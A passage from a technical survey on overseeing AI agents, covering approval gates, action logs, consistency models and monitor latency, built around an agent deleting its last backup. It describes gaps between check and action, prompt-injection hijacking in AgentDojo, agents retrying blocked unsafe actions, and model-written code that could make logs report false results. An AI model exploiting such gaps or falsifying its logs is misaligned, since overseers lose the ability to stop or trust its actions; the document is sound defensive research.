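A database can hold what a transaction has read under a lock or in a snapshot because the transaction is short, but an agent may think for minutes while everything it read changes. The happened-before order doesn't depend on duration, so r2 and a1 stay in the same order whether the model took one second or ten minutes to write the command, though a longer generation gives an entry like r3 more time to appear before a1 is issued. In AsyncLLM, even the basis can grow while the model writes, so one record per action may be too coarse.

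An agent's tools can change while it works, which has no equivalent in relational databases. The overseer can treat a tool's definition as another input to the model. If the provider changes "delete snapshot" so that it also deletes older copies, the agent's reasoning describes a different action from the one that runs. Recording the version of each tool definition in the context log would let the overseer detect this without a new theory of consistency.

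Databases recover from errors by undoing writes, but many of an agent's actions, such as sending an email or completing a payment, can't be undone. This is a serious objection to any scheme that lets an action run and checks it later. It doesn't affect the history, because recording what came next doesn't require undoing a1.

Khan also assumes that a model always produces the same output for the same input. The proofs don't use this assumption, which matters only when someone infers from a stale value that the agent would have acted differently with a fresh one. The same limit applies to reasoning and action. An overseer can tell from the record that r3 wasn't part of the basis of a1, but not that the agent would have kept S if r3 had been. Rerunning the model many times with r3 in its context would give a probability that it keeps S, much as Khan's test with old and new values gave a probability.

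Khan sets aside the models in Viotti and Vukolić's survey partly because they deal with delays in copying data across a network, whereas the agents' main problem is slow generation. An overseer's screen is subject to those copying delays, so the models fit the overseer better than they fit Khan's agents. Khan also describes a fifth anomaly, split view, in which readers of different copies see different values, but it falls outside the main model, which has only one copy of the memory.

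### Current memory and an old plan

Updating information in an agent's memory doesn't update the stored decisions based on it. *Fresh Memory, Stale Plans* (Chen, Wang and Brinton, 2026) describes a planner that stores a plan to ship an order. The customer then cancels, which creates a new version of the requirement. Another agent retrieves the latest plan and the latest requirement, but the plan is still based on the old requirement. The agent follows the plan and ships the order.

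For each input x on which an action depends, three versions matter:

- F(x) is the version behind the plan.
- C(x) is the version the acting agent holds.
- H(x) is the current version, according to whoever owns the input.

The agent's memory is current if C(x) = H(x) for every such input. The plan has what the researchers call derivation currency if F(x) = H(x). In the shipping example, F is version 3 while C and H are version 4, so the memory is current but the plan lacks derivation currency. If an overseer's screen showed the plan beside the current requirement, the display would be up to date, but it would still look as if the agent had planned to ship a cancelled order.

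In 30 exploratory runs, only 3 acting agents had an outdated requirement, but 28 worked from a plan based on one. Fifteen took the wrong action despite having the new requirement, while 10 noticed the problem and corrected course. The researchers chose this way of counting after seeing the runs, and the measure they had set in advance did not reach its threshold, so they treat the result only as motivation.

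In a stronger, controlled test, they changed only the evidence given to an existing validator, which compares the versions an agent has read with the current ones. When the same session made and carried out the plan, the validator caught all 30 changed requirements. After a handoff to another agent, it caught none, because its log of the second agent's reads contained only the new version. It caught all 30 again once it also received the versions on which the inherited plan was based.

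Chen and colleagues' system, PlanFence, stores those versions as links in the plan and compares them with the current versions before an action runs. In 30 live workflows with five agents each, the researchers changed a requirement after the planning stage. PlanFence completed all 30 correctly, whereas a system that only refreshed memory completed none. The comparison somewhat favors PlanFence, because the other system refreshed the acting agent's memory only after the agent had generated its action. In another version, the agent received the new requirement before generating its action and chose correctly in 28 of 30 tasks. All 30 still failed, because a later agent with old information took a wrong action.

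PlanFence delayed each action by 143 to 237 milliseconds over simulated mobile networks, however often the inputs changed. Announcing every change to every agent delayed each action by 52 milliseconds when changes were rare and 1,196 milliseconds when they were frequent. PlanFence allows only one new plan before it blocks the action, so constant changes can stop work altogether. It blocked all 30 trials when there were two relevant updates a second and replanning took two seconds.

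The links are useful to an overseer because ordinary program code writes them from the records it placed in the model's context, so they don't depend on the model's account of what it used. But they don't show that the model used those records, and any input the developers forget to declare goes unchecked.

### A correct register and an uncancelled order

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Corrected Memory* that a memory can be entirely correct while the agents fail to do what it requires. Suppose a procurement agent places an order, someone revokes the approval, and the agent then has a duty to cancel by a deadline. The approval register records the revocation correctly, and every read of it is linearizable. The register's history is the same whether the agent cancels or not.

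Linearizability governs the register, but making only the register consistent does not ensure that the agent received the revocation, acted on it, or cancelled successfully. The researchers don't claim that linearizability has failed, and a specification that included orders and cancellations could cover the duty as well.

They call the missing property execution consistency and judge it from the evidence about each duty. The verdict is "violation" only if there was a problem, the duty was due, the record of the relevant events is complete, and no valid response appears in it. If the record may be missing a cancellation, the verdict is "undetermined". A cancellation request supports a verdict of "no violation" only if the cancellation succeeds and is still in force at the deadline.

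To find out which evidence matters, the researchers built 450 pairs of runs. Human annotators judged that in 398 pairs one run fulfilled the duty and the other violated it. The researchers then removed one kind of evidence from each pair, such as whether the agent had received a message or whether a repair was still in place at the deadline. This made the two records identical in 328 of the 398 pairs (82.4%), so no judge could have told them apart. Restoring the evidence separated 321 of the 328 (97.9%). The researchers designed the pairs around these kinds of evidence, so the percentages don't measure how often ordinary logs lack them.

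Old information rarely seems to be the main problem in ordinary logs. Annotators found violations in 43 of 360 existing runs, and reliance on a replaced value was not the primary fault in any of them. In 29 of the 43, an agent had made a claim or commitment that its evidence didn't support. This agrees with Khan's finding of zero cases in 600, although both searches could have missed stale values where the logs didn't record what each agent read.

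Yu and colleagues also built a diagnostic program, CAVERT, in which language models extract the evidence from a log and fixed rules turn it into a verdict. It judged 87.1% of 720 runs correctly, compared with 80.6% for a language model given the same duties and 78.9% for rules alone. When the researchers removed many of the confirmations from another set of logs, CAVERT's accuracy fell to 66.1%. In 25 of 76 cases where the remaining evidence could not establish whether a violation had occurred, it reported no violation. An overseer would read that as reassurance, so a program that extracts evidence with a language model needs its own tests for whether it reports when the evidence is insufficient.

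## Tying an action to the reasoning and approval it relied on

PlanFence checks the inputs behind a stored plan before it lets an action run. A developer could check the reasoning behind an action in a similar way. A program would record how much of the trace the model had in its context when it generated the action. It would then hold the action until an overseer who could see at least that much of the trace approved it.

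### Stamps and approvals

The mechanism has four steps:

1. **Number the entries.** A program appends every input, trace entry and action to a log that nobody can edit, and numbers the entries in each stream.
2. **Stamp the action.** When the model generates an action, the program records how many entries from each stream were in its context.
3. **Record what the overseer read.** An approval names the exact command and gives the number of entries from each stream that the overseer had read, without gaps.
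4. **Compare the two.** The gate releases the action only if the approval covers the stamp.

If the stamp counts sᵢ entries from stream i and the overseer had read vᵢ of them, the approval covers the stamp when

vᵢ ≥ sᵢ for every stream i.

This is the condition B(a) ⊆ V(t), with t as the moment of approval. In the snapshot example, the log might look like this:

| Position | Entry | Recorded with it |
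|---|---|---|
| 1 | List of snapshots | |
| 2 | r1, "snapshot S is old" | |
| 3 | r2, "delete S" | |
| 4 | a1 proposed | Stamp: 1 input, 2 reasoning entries |
| 5 | a1 approved | Read: 1 input, 2 reasoning entries |
| 6 | r3, "S is the last backup, keep it" | |
| 7 | a1 released | |

The gate releases a1 because the approval covers its stamp. An investigator can confirm from the log that the approver had read everything in the basis of a1, but the agent still deletes its last backup even though the warning, r3, is already in the log. The same would happen if r3 had arrived just before the approval but hadn't yet appeared on the approver's screen, because the stamp requires only two reasoning entries. To catch r3, the gate must also compare the entries the approver had read with the entries now in the log.

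Working systems contain most of these parts, though none of those described below ties its approvals to numbered reasoning entries. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent runtime built at Amazon. A single program writes each agent's log and recomputes what the model sees from that log before each call. The log also records when the agent condenses its conversation or goes back to an earlier point. A log position therefore identifies what was in the model's context almost exactly, except for a few notes that L3M adds for each model and doesn't log. A count of entries alone isn't enough once the agent has dropped some. In AsyncLLM, streams read each other as they write, so the stamp would need one count for the command's first token and another for its last.

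The approval has to name the exact command because some products have run commands that the user's approval didn't cover. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 published security advisories about such failures in three agent products. In 12 of them, nothing had changed between the approval and the action. For example, the coding tool Cursor showed the user a command but ran it with arguments that the display had hidden. Thirteen of the advisories concern a single product, so they don't indicate how common the problem is.

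Some logs couldn't support stamps. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a tamper-evident log of agents' actions that deliberately leaves out the model's reasoning, because traces differ between providers, raise privacy and intellectual property concerns, and may be covered by contracts that forbid customers to log them. A log could avoid some of these problems by storing only a number and a hash (a short fingerprint of the text) for each entry. But whoever computes the hash needs the raw trace, which many developers don't have.

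### LogAct: log first, then vote, then act

Balakrishnan, Bharambe and colleagues (2026), in *LogAct*, describe a system from Meta in which an agent has to log a command, called an intention, before running it. Separate programs handle four stages:

1. **Inferring.** The Driver sends the latest input to the model and logs the model's output, followed by the intention it contains.
2. **Voting.** One or more Voters read the intention and log their votes. A Voter can be a set of fixed rules or another language model.
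3. **Deciding.** The Decider counts the votes under the current policy and logs either a commit or an abort.
4. **Executing.** The Executor runs the committed intention and logs the result, which starts the next round. After an abort, the agent goes straight back to inferring.

The programs communicate only through the log, and each may read or write only certain types of entry.

| Entry type | Written by | Read by | In the snapshot example |
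|---|---|---|---|
| Mail | Users and other agents | Driver | "Free some disk space" |
| Inference output | Driver | Driver, optionally Voters | r1 and r2 |
| Intention | Driver | Voters | a1, the command to delete S |
| Vote | Voters | Decider, optionally other Voters | A vote for a1 |
| Commit | Decider | Executor | a1 may run |
| Abort | Decider | Driver | a1 may not run |
| Result | Executor | Driver | "S deleted" |
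| Policy | Mainly administrators | All | One vote in favor is enough |

A ninth type records the model's input, which makes it close to a context log. The log is linearizable, so reads are never out of date.

If the programs work as intended, a command runs only after the log holds the intention and any votes the policy requires (one policy requires none). An overseer can therefore see each command while there is still time to stop it. If the Executor crashes halfway through a deletion, the log shows what it was trying to do. The restarted Executor doesn't automatically repeat the command, and any repair has to go through the Voters as a new intention.

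The votes can be wrong. Balakrishnan and colleagues tested LogAct on AgentDojo, a set of tasks in which attackers plant text in emails and files to hijack the agent. With an older model, 48.2% of attacks succeeded without protection and 1.4% with a rule-based Voter. The remaining attacks only changed the model's reply, so there was no intention to vote on. The test favored the Voter, because a language model had written its rules after looking at the older model's runs on the same test. The rules also blocked a lot of legitimate work, so success on ordinary tasks fell from 81.4% to 49.5%. Adding a second Voter, a language model that could overrule the rules, raised it to 78.4%.

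The log can also be wrong about what happened. The Executor runs code written by the model, which could alter the Executor so that it logs false results. LogAct runs the Voters and the Decider on separate infrastructure, where the Executor can't change them or cast votes in their name. Someone still has to compare the log with the real environment to catch a false result.

LogAct has no rule for reasoning logged after the vote, because it assumes a single line of reasoning with at most one intention pending. If a second stream logged r3 at that point, the Decider would still commit a1, because it reads only votes and policy. A user message such as "keep S" might not stop a1 either. If it arrives while the Driver is waiting for the result of a1, the Driver saves it for the next call to the model. A person who wants to stop a1 has to do so through a Voter.

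A Voter also can't safely rely on what it sees in the environment, which may change before the action runs. Suppose a counter must never go below zero. A Voter sees that it stands at 1 and approves an intention to subtract 1, but another program subtracts 1 first. The Voter can instead check whether the command prevents this, for instance by locking the counter or subtracting only if the result is valid. Likewise, a Voter shouldn't approve "delete S" because it sees a second backup, but it could approve "delete S only if another backup exists", provided that the tool checks for the backup and deletes S in one operation.

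### The gap between check and use

Security researchers call this problem "time of check to time of use". Lilienthal and Hong (2025) published an early study of it in language-model agents, *Mind the Gap*. They examined 66 office, travel, banking and messaging tasks that need at least two tool calls, and judged that in 56 of them the agent could read something, such as a calendar, and then act on it after it had changed. Combining pairs of calls into single tools cut the average gap between the two calls from 1.70 seconds to 0.07, which leaves less time for a change but doesn't rule one out.

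An action can wait hours for a person's approval. LangChain, a popular framework for building agents, shows the reviewer the state at the time the model requested the action, then runs the approved action without checking whether that state has changed. Santos-Grueiro changed the relevant facts or permissions while approvals were pending. In the 23 runs that reached this stage, LangChain carried out all 28 writes, although none still had valid approval. If the agent keeps working during the review, a rejection may arrive after it has already done things that depend on the rejected action (*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, 2026).

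Agents do not reliably notice such changes themselves. Santos-Grueiro tested this in 36 runs per model, with a prompt telling the agent to act only while its approval and the conditions behind it still held. Without a notice that something had changed, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 25 runs without valid authority, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 completed 30. A notice cut these to 1 and 0. For a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, it cut the number only from 26 to 15, mostly because the model issued the write before the notice could arrive. A notice also cannot help if the change comes after the last thing the agent reads, so the gate has to check at the moment of the action.

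### Three ways to check for a change

The gate's designers have to decide which changes should stop an action. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) introduces ShiftGuard, a test that compares three ways to make this decision across 16 operations, such as restarting a job or deleting a file. One operation promotes a data snapshot, a saved dataset that has to pass validation before others use it. The agent reads that the snapshot has passed and is at version 17, but something changes before the agent writes.

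| Change | Version afterwards | Block on any change | Block on a new version | Block on a broken condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The snapshot fails validation | 18 | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks |
| Somebody updates its audit record | 18 | Blocks | Blocks | Allows |
| A monitoring note appears elsewhere | 17 | Blocks | Allows | Allows |

The researchers forced changes like these into the gap in a real database. With no check, 45.5% of all attempts ended in an unsafe write. All three checks brought this to zero for the dangers that the conditions covered. Each check was also tested on 1,600 harmless changes. The any-change check blocked the write after all of them, the version check after 80%, and the condition check after none. The version check's figure was 80% because four out of five harmless changes in the test happened to raise the version number.

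The condition check depends on somebody having written down the right conditions. Zheng and colleagues added five dangers that the conditions didn't mention:

- a job starts using a file that the agent is about to delete
- the approval for a new access right expires
- somebody promotes a newer snapshot first
- another key rotation is already under way
- the quota for extra workers runs out

The condition check let all five through every time. The other two checks caught three of them because those three happened to change the version of the record that the agent was about to write. Both checks missed the new use of the file and the exhausted quota, which the database stores in other tables.

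An action's version stamp should come from the program that assembles the context, never from the model's own account of what it has read. In a replay of 3,456 proposals from three small models, 4.9% of decisions ended in an unsafe write when the model supplied the version number, and none did when the program supplied the number it had recorded at the time of the read. The failures happened when a model was shown, for example, version 17 but wrote 18. If the snapshot then failed validation and moved to version 18, the numbers matched and the write went through. Phi-4-mini got the number wrong in 43.7% of its proposals.

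A blocked agent may try again. When the researchers told agents only that the version had changed and let them read a possibly outdated copy, the agents repeated the unsafe action after 48.2% of blocks. Giving them the current state and naming the condition that had failed reduced the rate to 1.6%. A gate that stops a1 should therefore give the agent the reason, for instance that S is the only backup of its disk.

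### When new reasoning should void an approval

The same choice applies when an agent keeps reasoning while its action waits. The gate could void an approval whenever anything new enters the log, whenever the reasoning stream grows, or only when a stated condition fails. Under either of the first two rules, an agent that never stops reasoning might never be able to act on an approval.

Voiding an approval on every change can be sensible for something that rarely changes. In L3M, a person's approval of a Makefile (a file of build commands) is a hash of the exact text they read, so any edit cancels it. This is reasonable because almost any edit could change what runs. But a reasoning trace grows all the time, and most new entries probably have no bearing on the pending action.

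Lyu, Ren and colleagues (2026) use the example of a refund in *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts* to argue for stating the conditions an action depends on. An agent proposes to refund £80 to a customer for a defective product, under a limit of £100, and waits for approval. If the limit falls to £90, the refund can still go ahead. If the customer's display name changes, the program only has to refresh the name. If there was no defect after all, the agent should plan again. If the limit falls to £50 or a colleague has already paid the refund, the program must block it. All of these changes raise a version number, and they argue that such an increase "should trigger inspection, not automatic invalidation".

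A system called ATR stores the conditions behind each pending action and rechecks those that a change could affect. In 210,000 simulated runs, it released no invalid actions and stopped no valid ones, while a rule of replanning after every version change discarded all 84,000 plans that were still valid. The runs repeat only 15 cases, and the developers wrote both the conditions and the correct answers, so the result shows little more than that the program follows its rules. When the researchers randomly deleted the link to the one condition that mattered in 1%, 5% and 10% of runs, ATR released invalid actions in 0.95%, 5.05% and 9.97%, because it did not recheck conditions whose links were missing.

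In ATR, free-form reasoning can help an auditor, but only conditions that a program can test count towards authorising an action. For the deletion of S, the obvious condition is that another backup of the same disk exists. A gate that tested this against the provider's list would block a1 whether or not the agent wrote r3.

But r3 differs from the changes in these experiments, because nothing about S has changed. S was already the last backup when the approver agreed to the deletion, and the agent has only just realised it. If the developers forgot to state the condition, every check on the state of S will pass, and r3 will be the only sign that something is wrong. So ignoring new reasoning unless it breaks a stated condition would be a mistake, at least for actions that nobody can undo.

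A reasonable compromise is to let new reasoning pause an approval without automatically cancelling it. Before releasing a1, the gate would check the stated conditions and pass any entries the approver hadn't read to a monitor. If the monitor found nothing relevant, the approval would stand. If it found an objection or its result was unclear, a1 would go back to the approver. For actions that are easy to undo, checking the stated conditions would probably be enough.

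This compromise has two weaknesses. If the monitor misreads r3, S is lost. The agent may also write r4 while the monitor is still reading r3, so the gate needs a cut-off. It can either pause the reasoning stream for the last check, which adds to the delay, or fix a log position after which new entries don't count.

New reasoning should only be able to hold an action back, since a mistaken objection just causes a delay. If the agent writes "another backup exists, go ahead", that sentence shouldn't restore a cancelled approval, because the model may be mistaken and a program can check the provider's list of backups instead.

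### An approval that nobody gave

A gate can check every part of an approval and still release an action that nobody approved. Santos-Grueiro gives an example with a support ticket:

1. Approval 3 allows a change to the ticket at version 7.
2. The ticket moves to version 8.
3. Approval 4 allows the change at version 8.
4. Somebody revokes approval 4. Approval 3 is still in force.

Suppose the gate asks two questions. Is there an approval in force? Yes, approval 3. Does an approval name the ticket's current version? Yes, approval 4. Both answers are correct, but the only approval for version 8 has been revoked. The gate has checked that

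for every required part, some approval supplies it,

when it should have checked that

some approval supplies every required part.

The same thing could happen with reasoning entries. One overseer reads r1 and r2 and approves a1. After r3 arrives, a second overseer reads all three entries, approves too quickly, then realizes what r3 means and withdraws the approval. A gate that checks separately whether an approval is in force and whether an approver has read the whole trace will find both conditions met. It will then delete S, relying on the second overseer's reading even though that reading led them to withdraw.

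Santos-Grueiro's remedy, commit-time authorization, requires a single complete approval at the moment the action takes effect. That approval must still be in force, match the exact command, and rest on facts that are still true. Any steps it depends on must be complete, and nobody may have cancelled the branch of work it belongs to. The service responsible for each part of the approval signs it together with the approval's identifier, and the gate rejects a set of parts whose identifiers differ. A computer-checked proof shows that an approval accepted under this rule is in force and was given for the current version, as long as the services sign honestly and never reuse an identifier, and the policy requires a version. The paper's examples of mixed approvals were all constructed for it, so nobody knows how often approvals are mixed in practice.

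One complete approval is enough under this rule, even if another has lapsed. If a third overseer had read all three entries and approved a1, the second overseer's withdrawal wouldn't stop a1. Developers who want every overseer to have a veto need to add a separate condition that no overseer has objected.

### One step for the check and the write

An approval can go out of date without being revoked. In an experiment from *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2026), one session of a coding agent read a file and queued a change to it for approval. A second session then got its own approval and saved a newer version. When the first session's change was approved, the program checked the requester, the target file and the permission, but it didn't compare versions, so it overwrote the newer file. This was the only live run that tested the situation. In 300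 controlled cases, a program that did compare versions blocked all 160 outdated writes and carried out all 140 valid ones.

Zhang and colleagues call the missing property consumer-time validity, meaning that whatever a program relies on must be valid when the program uses it. An earlier record of approval can't establish this. An expiry time is no substitute, because a short one penalises careful reviewers and a long one leaves another session plenty of time to change the file.

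Even a correct comparison can come too early:

1. The gate finds that the file is still at version 5, as approved.
2. Another session saves version 6.
3. The gate writes its change and wipes out version 6.

The comparison and the write therefore have to be one atomic step, with nothing able to happen between them. A database can do this with a single command such as "write this if the version is still 5". In the ShiftGuard test, when the researchers placed a change exactly between the check and the write, a program that used separate commands for the two had 45.5% unsafe writes, the same as with no check. When changes were randomly timed, it made an unsafe write in at most 0.2% of attempts. An ordinary test run could easily miss a gap that small, but somebody who can control the timing could exploit it.

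The atomic step has to include every fact the action depends on. Lyu and colleagues changed a refund policy, held outside the order record, just after the check. A write conditional on the order's version went through in all 100 trials because the order itself hadn't changed. Adding the policy's version to the condition stopped all 100. Zheng and colleagues tested a harder case, in which a job starts using a file just before the file is deleted. They made the deletion command search for such uses, but the deletion still went wrong in all 100 trials in which a new use was being saved at the same moment, because the search could miss a use that the other program hadn't finished saving. They fixed this by making both programs take the same lock first.

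A shared lock is difficult when one company's service holds the approval and another's holds the data. Santos-Grueiro has the approval service issue a short-lived reservation for one exact action. The data service uses up the reservation as part of the write. If somebody revokes the approval after the reservation is issued, the action can still go ahead until the reservation expires. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) also makes approvals single-use, so a retry or a second worker can't reuse the same approval.

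For the reasoning trace, a shared log can provide the atomic step without a lock. LogAct already resolves a similar race between two Drivers. If a new Driver takes over at position 9 and the old one's intention is logged at position 10, every program that reads the log ignores that intention. An Executor could similarly ignore a release if reasoning was logged before it but after the last entry that the approver or the monitor had read. In the snapshot example, r3 at position 6 would invalidate the release at position 7. If r3 had been logged at position 8, it would have been too late.

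That rule makes the decision atomic within the log, but the command still has to reach the cloud provider. Another program might delete the only other backup while the command is on its way. To prevent this, the provider would have to check for a second backup and delete S in one operation. If its interface doesn't offer that, the developers can only shorten the time between the check and the deletion, not eliminate it.

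## What each guarantee costs in waiting time

A gate holds an action until somebody has read the reasoning behind it. A consistency guarantee can also delay a log entry or a screen refresh until the machines agree. Computer scientists have proved minimums for some of these waits, but the proofs only cover the time to send entries between machines, which is usually milliseconds. A language model can then take half a minute to judge an entry.

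### The shortest possible waits

Suppose a message between two machines takes at most d seconds and at least d − u, so that u is the uncertainty in the delay. Lipton and Sandberg proved that under sequential consistency, the slowest read and the slowest write together take at least as long as the slowest message:

read time + write time ≥ d.

Two streams that check on each other show why. The reasoning stream writes r3 and then checks the action log, while the action stream writes a1 and then checks the trace. If each stream takes less than the message delay d to do both steps, both may finish before either one's message arrives. Each check then misses the other stream's write, which is impossible in any single order of the four operations.

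Attiya and Welch proved in *Sequential Consistency versus Linearizability* that this bound holds even if all the clocks agree perfectly. They also showed that designers can choose whether reads or writes wait. In one of their algorithms, every machine answers reads immediately from its own copy of the data. The writer broadcasts each write so that all machines receive writes in the same order, and the write finishes when the writer receives its own message, after at most 2d. Another algorithm makes writes immediate and reads slow.

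Linearizability requires longer waits. Unless the clocks agree perfectly, the slowest read takes at least u/4 and the slowest write at least u/2, so neither can be immediate. The proof uses a technique called shifting, which moves one machine's events in time in a way that no machine can detect.

Let messages take between 1 and 5 seconds, so d = 5 and u = 4. Two overseers, P and Q, take turns reading the log, P at even seconds and Q at odd seconds. Suppose each read takes less than one second, which is u/4. While they do this, the agent saves a1, and every message happens to take 3 seconds. At some point one overseer sees the old log and the other, reading next, sees the new one. Say P finds no deletion at second 4 and Q finds one at second 5.

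If everything at Q happens two seconds earlier, including the readings on Q's clock, messages to Q take 1 second instead of 3, and messages from Q take 5. Both delays are allowed. Every machine still receives the same messages at the same times on its own clock, so every read returns the same result. But Q now finds the deletion at second 3, and P finds no deletion at second 4. Linearizability forbids this, because a later read can't return an older log. So reads can't all be faster than u/4. A similar argument that shifts two writers shows that writes can't all be faster than u/2.

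The bounds depend on how much the delay varies, not on how long it is. In *Attiya and Welch*, a talk about the paper, Kleppmann (2015) concludes that a linearizable database will inevitably be slow on a network with highly variable delays.

### Which bounds apply to an overseer

The u/4 bound applies only when there are at least two readers and a separate writer, and the u/2 bound only when there are at least two writers and a separate reader, so neither applies to a single stream with a single overseer. An entry can still take up to d to reach the overseer, so either the agent waits up to d after each entry and the overseer reads immediately, or the agent never waits and each refresh takes d. The second option is usually better for oversight because a slower refresh doesn't slow the agent.

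Many real systems have more participants. The snapshot agent has two streams, and a person and a monitoring program may both read its log. Attiya and Welch also prove the u/2 bound for adding items to a queue, which resembles adding entries to a log. If delays varied by 100 milliseconds, the bounds would be 25 milliseconds for a read and 50 for a write.

Under sequential consistency, an overseer who only reads doesn't have to wait, but the screen may be very out of date. In *On Composition and Implementation of Sequential Consistency*, Perrin, Petrolia and colleagues (2016) studied systems with no limit on message delays, in which fewer than half the machines may crash. They found that a process has to wait only when it reads immediately after its own write. So an overseer who adds the note "a1 under investigation" and then refreshes the screen may have to wait.

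Perrin and colleagues also argue that linearizability's link to real time is "worthless" in such systems, because without a shared clock no program can distinguish linearizability from sequential consistency. Their argument doesn't apply to an overseer who has learned of the deletion from the cloud provider's email and can see that it is missing from the log.

Attiya and Welch assume that only communication takes time. With a language model, most of the time goes to computing, since a turn takes seconds and a message takes milliseconds. They also allow each process only one operation at a time, whereas a logging program can save one entry while the model generates the next. The agent has to wait for the log only if an entry must be saved before another step, such as sending the command.

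### Probably up to date

Many databases skip some of the waiting and accept that a read will occasionally be out of date. *Probabilistically Bounded Staleness for Practical Partial Quorums* (Bailis, Venkataraman and colleagues, 2012) works out how often this happens. In the databases it studies, each item has N copies. A write finishes when W copies have confirmed it, and a read returns the newest version among the first R replies. If R + W > N, every read includes at least one copy that has the latest finished write. Otherwise, a read may miss it.

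If the copies are chosen at random and writes spread no further, the chance of missing the newest version is

p = C(N − W, R) / C(N, R),

where C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r things from n. With three copies and R = W = 1, p is 2/3. The chance of missing all of the newest k versions is pᵏ, which for k = 10 is under 2%. If each new entry in the agent's log counts as a version, the overseer would then be fewer than ten entries behind at least 98% of the time.

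Real databases do better because each write keeps spreading to the other copies. The researchers therefore also calculated how long a reader has to wait after a write to be 99.9% sure of seeing it. They ran simulations based on response times from LinkedIn and the business network Yammer, plus a case with copies in distant data centres. The table shows the results for three copies with R = W = 1.

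| Modelled system | Chance of seeing a write immediately | Wait for 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn, solid-state drives | 97.4% | 1.85 ms |
| LinkedIn, spinning disks | 43.9% | 45.5 ms |
| Yammer | 89.3% | 1,364 ms |
| Distant data centres | 33% | 113 ms |

Yammer's wait is long because a few of its writes are very slow. Requiring two replies to each read shortens the wait to 202 milliseconds. A read and a write at the 99.9th percentile then take 43.3 milliseconds together, compared with 230 milliseconds for the fastest configuration that never misses a finished write.

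A delay of a fifth of a second doesn't matter to someone reading a dashboard. An approver should be more careful, because at 99.9% about one approval in a thousand would rely on a log that lacks its newest entry. The simulations also left out machine failures, which may be more common during the incidents an overseer wants to understand. They covered only single items, so they don't give the probability of seeing a1 without r1 and r2.

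Bailis and colleagues suggest a safeguard that adds little work. After the database answers a reader, it still receives replies from the slower copies, so it can compare them with its answer and report a mismatch. An approver's program could use this warning to recall an approval that hasn't taken effect yet. Some warnings would be false alarms caused by entries written after the read.

### Nearly linearizable, with shorter reads

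Helt, Burke and colleagues (2021), in *Regular Sequential Serializability and Regular Sequential Consistency*, found a way to shorten reads that doesn't rely on luck. They define two models, one for transactions and one for single operations. Both models put all operations in one order that respects causality, and both require a read to include every relevant write that finished before the read began.

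The regular sequential models relax only the rule for unfinished writes. Once any reader has seen a write that is still in progress, linearizability requires every later read to include it, while the regular sequential models require this only of reads that causally follow the first one. Helt and colleagues prove that every invariant, or condition on an application's state that always holds, is preserved when the stronger model is replaced with its regular sequential version, unless the application needs synchronised clocks. For example, if a gate never releases a command without an approval when it uses a linearizable log, it won't release one without an approval on a regular sequential log either.

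People may still notice a difference. For example, one overseer might see r3 while the agent is still saving it, then phone a colleague who refreshes and doesn't find it. Helt and colleagues expect such anomalies to be rare and to last a few seconds at most. The email about S isn't a problem if the agent finished logging a1 before it sent the command. *A Unified, Practical, and Understandable Model of Non-transactional Consistency Levels* (2024) recommends regular sequential consistency where "external causality is not an issue". Because overseers do talk to each other, the first overseer's program could run what Helt and colleagues call a real-time fence before the phone call. This operation ensures that all later reads are at least as recent as what that overseer has seen.

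The time saved depends on how often reads collide with unfinished writes. In Gryff, a linearizable database, a read fetches the latest value from several copies. If the values differ, the read must save the newest one to enough copies before finishing, which takes a second round trip. A variant of Gryff finishes the read after the first round trip and attaches the value to the reader's next request. In a simulated worldwide network with frequent collisions, this cut the 99th-percentile read time from 234 to 145 milliseconds. When only 2% of operations collided, it was 145 milliseconds for both versions. A variant of Google's Spanner database cut the 99th-percentile time for read-only transactions by 49%, or 135 milliseconds, under the heaviest contention tested.

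Such collisions would happen in an agent's newest log entries, since an overseer following the agent live often reads them just as the agent writes them. Even so, the time saved is about a tenth of a second.

### Recording, delivering and reading

The total wait is the time it takes to save an entry, deliver it to the overseer, and have the overseer read and judge it. Consistency models affect the time for saving and delivery.

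Recording can be very fast. A conditional write, for example, can take under a millisecond.

*ROSMonitoring in Action* (Paltrinieri and Ferrando, 2026) measured the delay from intercepting a robot's actions and sending them to a checking program. With one pair of programs exchanging actions, this added about 5 to 8 milliseconds per action. Across all configurations, the median reached 16.8 milliseconds for the longest results. The checking program approved everything, so these figures include almost no time for judging the actions. The robot software still ran 6.5 times slower in the median test, because the test actions were tiny calculations that took a few milliseconds each. An extra 8 milliseconds would be unnoticeable in an agent's turn of several seconds.

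Reading times vary greatly with the question. *StateMirror* (Shan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that checks whether the files, modules and other things a coding agent's command refers to exist. The program took a median of 1.5 milliseconds, although one check in twenty took 307 milliseconds or more. Three language models judging the same commands had medians of 14.5 to 17.7 seconds, and for two of them, one judgement in a hundred took over three minutes. The program was also more accurate than any of the models, but it only checks whether a command can run, not whether it should. A check of this kind would allow the deletion of snapshot S because the snapshot exists.

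A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning answers the harder question but takes longer. *The Agent Knew* (Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram, 2026) reports that one such monitor took 33 seconds per call, with a tenth of calls taking 55 seconds or more. The agents it monitored took 5.8, 8.8 and 30 seconds per turn, depending on the model. The monitor is slow mainly because it also reasons, writing an average of about 1,800 tokens per call.

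Some agents act even faster. In *Bistable by Construction*, Modgil (2026) measured a median of 1.53 seconds between actions in a simple coding setup. The sample had only 65 intervals, all from a small, fast model working on small projects, and Modgil reports that frontier models act more slowly.

| Operation | Part of the wait | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional write | Recording | Under 1 ms |
| Intercepting a robot action and sending it for a check | Recording and delivering | 5 to 8 ms |
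| Linearizable read across continents, 99th percentile | Delivering | 234 ms |
| Checking that a command's files and modules exist | Reading | 1.5 ms |
| Language model judging the same command | Reading | 14.5 to 17.7 s |
| Language model reading an agent's reasoning | Reading | 33 s |

These measurements come from different machines and tasks, but hardware differences are unlikely to explain a gap between milliseconds and tens of seconds. The agent's speed therefore depends much less on which consistency guarantee is chosen than on which actions a model has to read before they run.

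An overseer that is itself an agent also needs time to notice that there is something to read. In *SentinelBench* (2026), a test of agents that watch for events, median reaction times on tasks the agents completed ranged from 23 to 124 seconds across six combinations of model and waiting method.

### What a gate costs the agent

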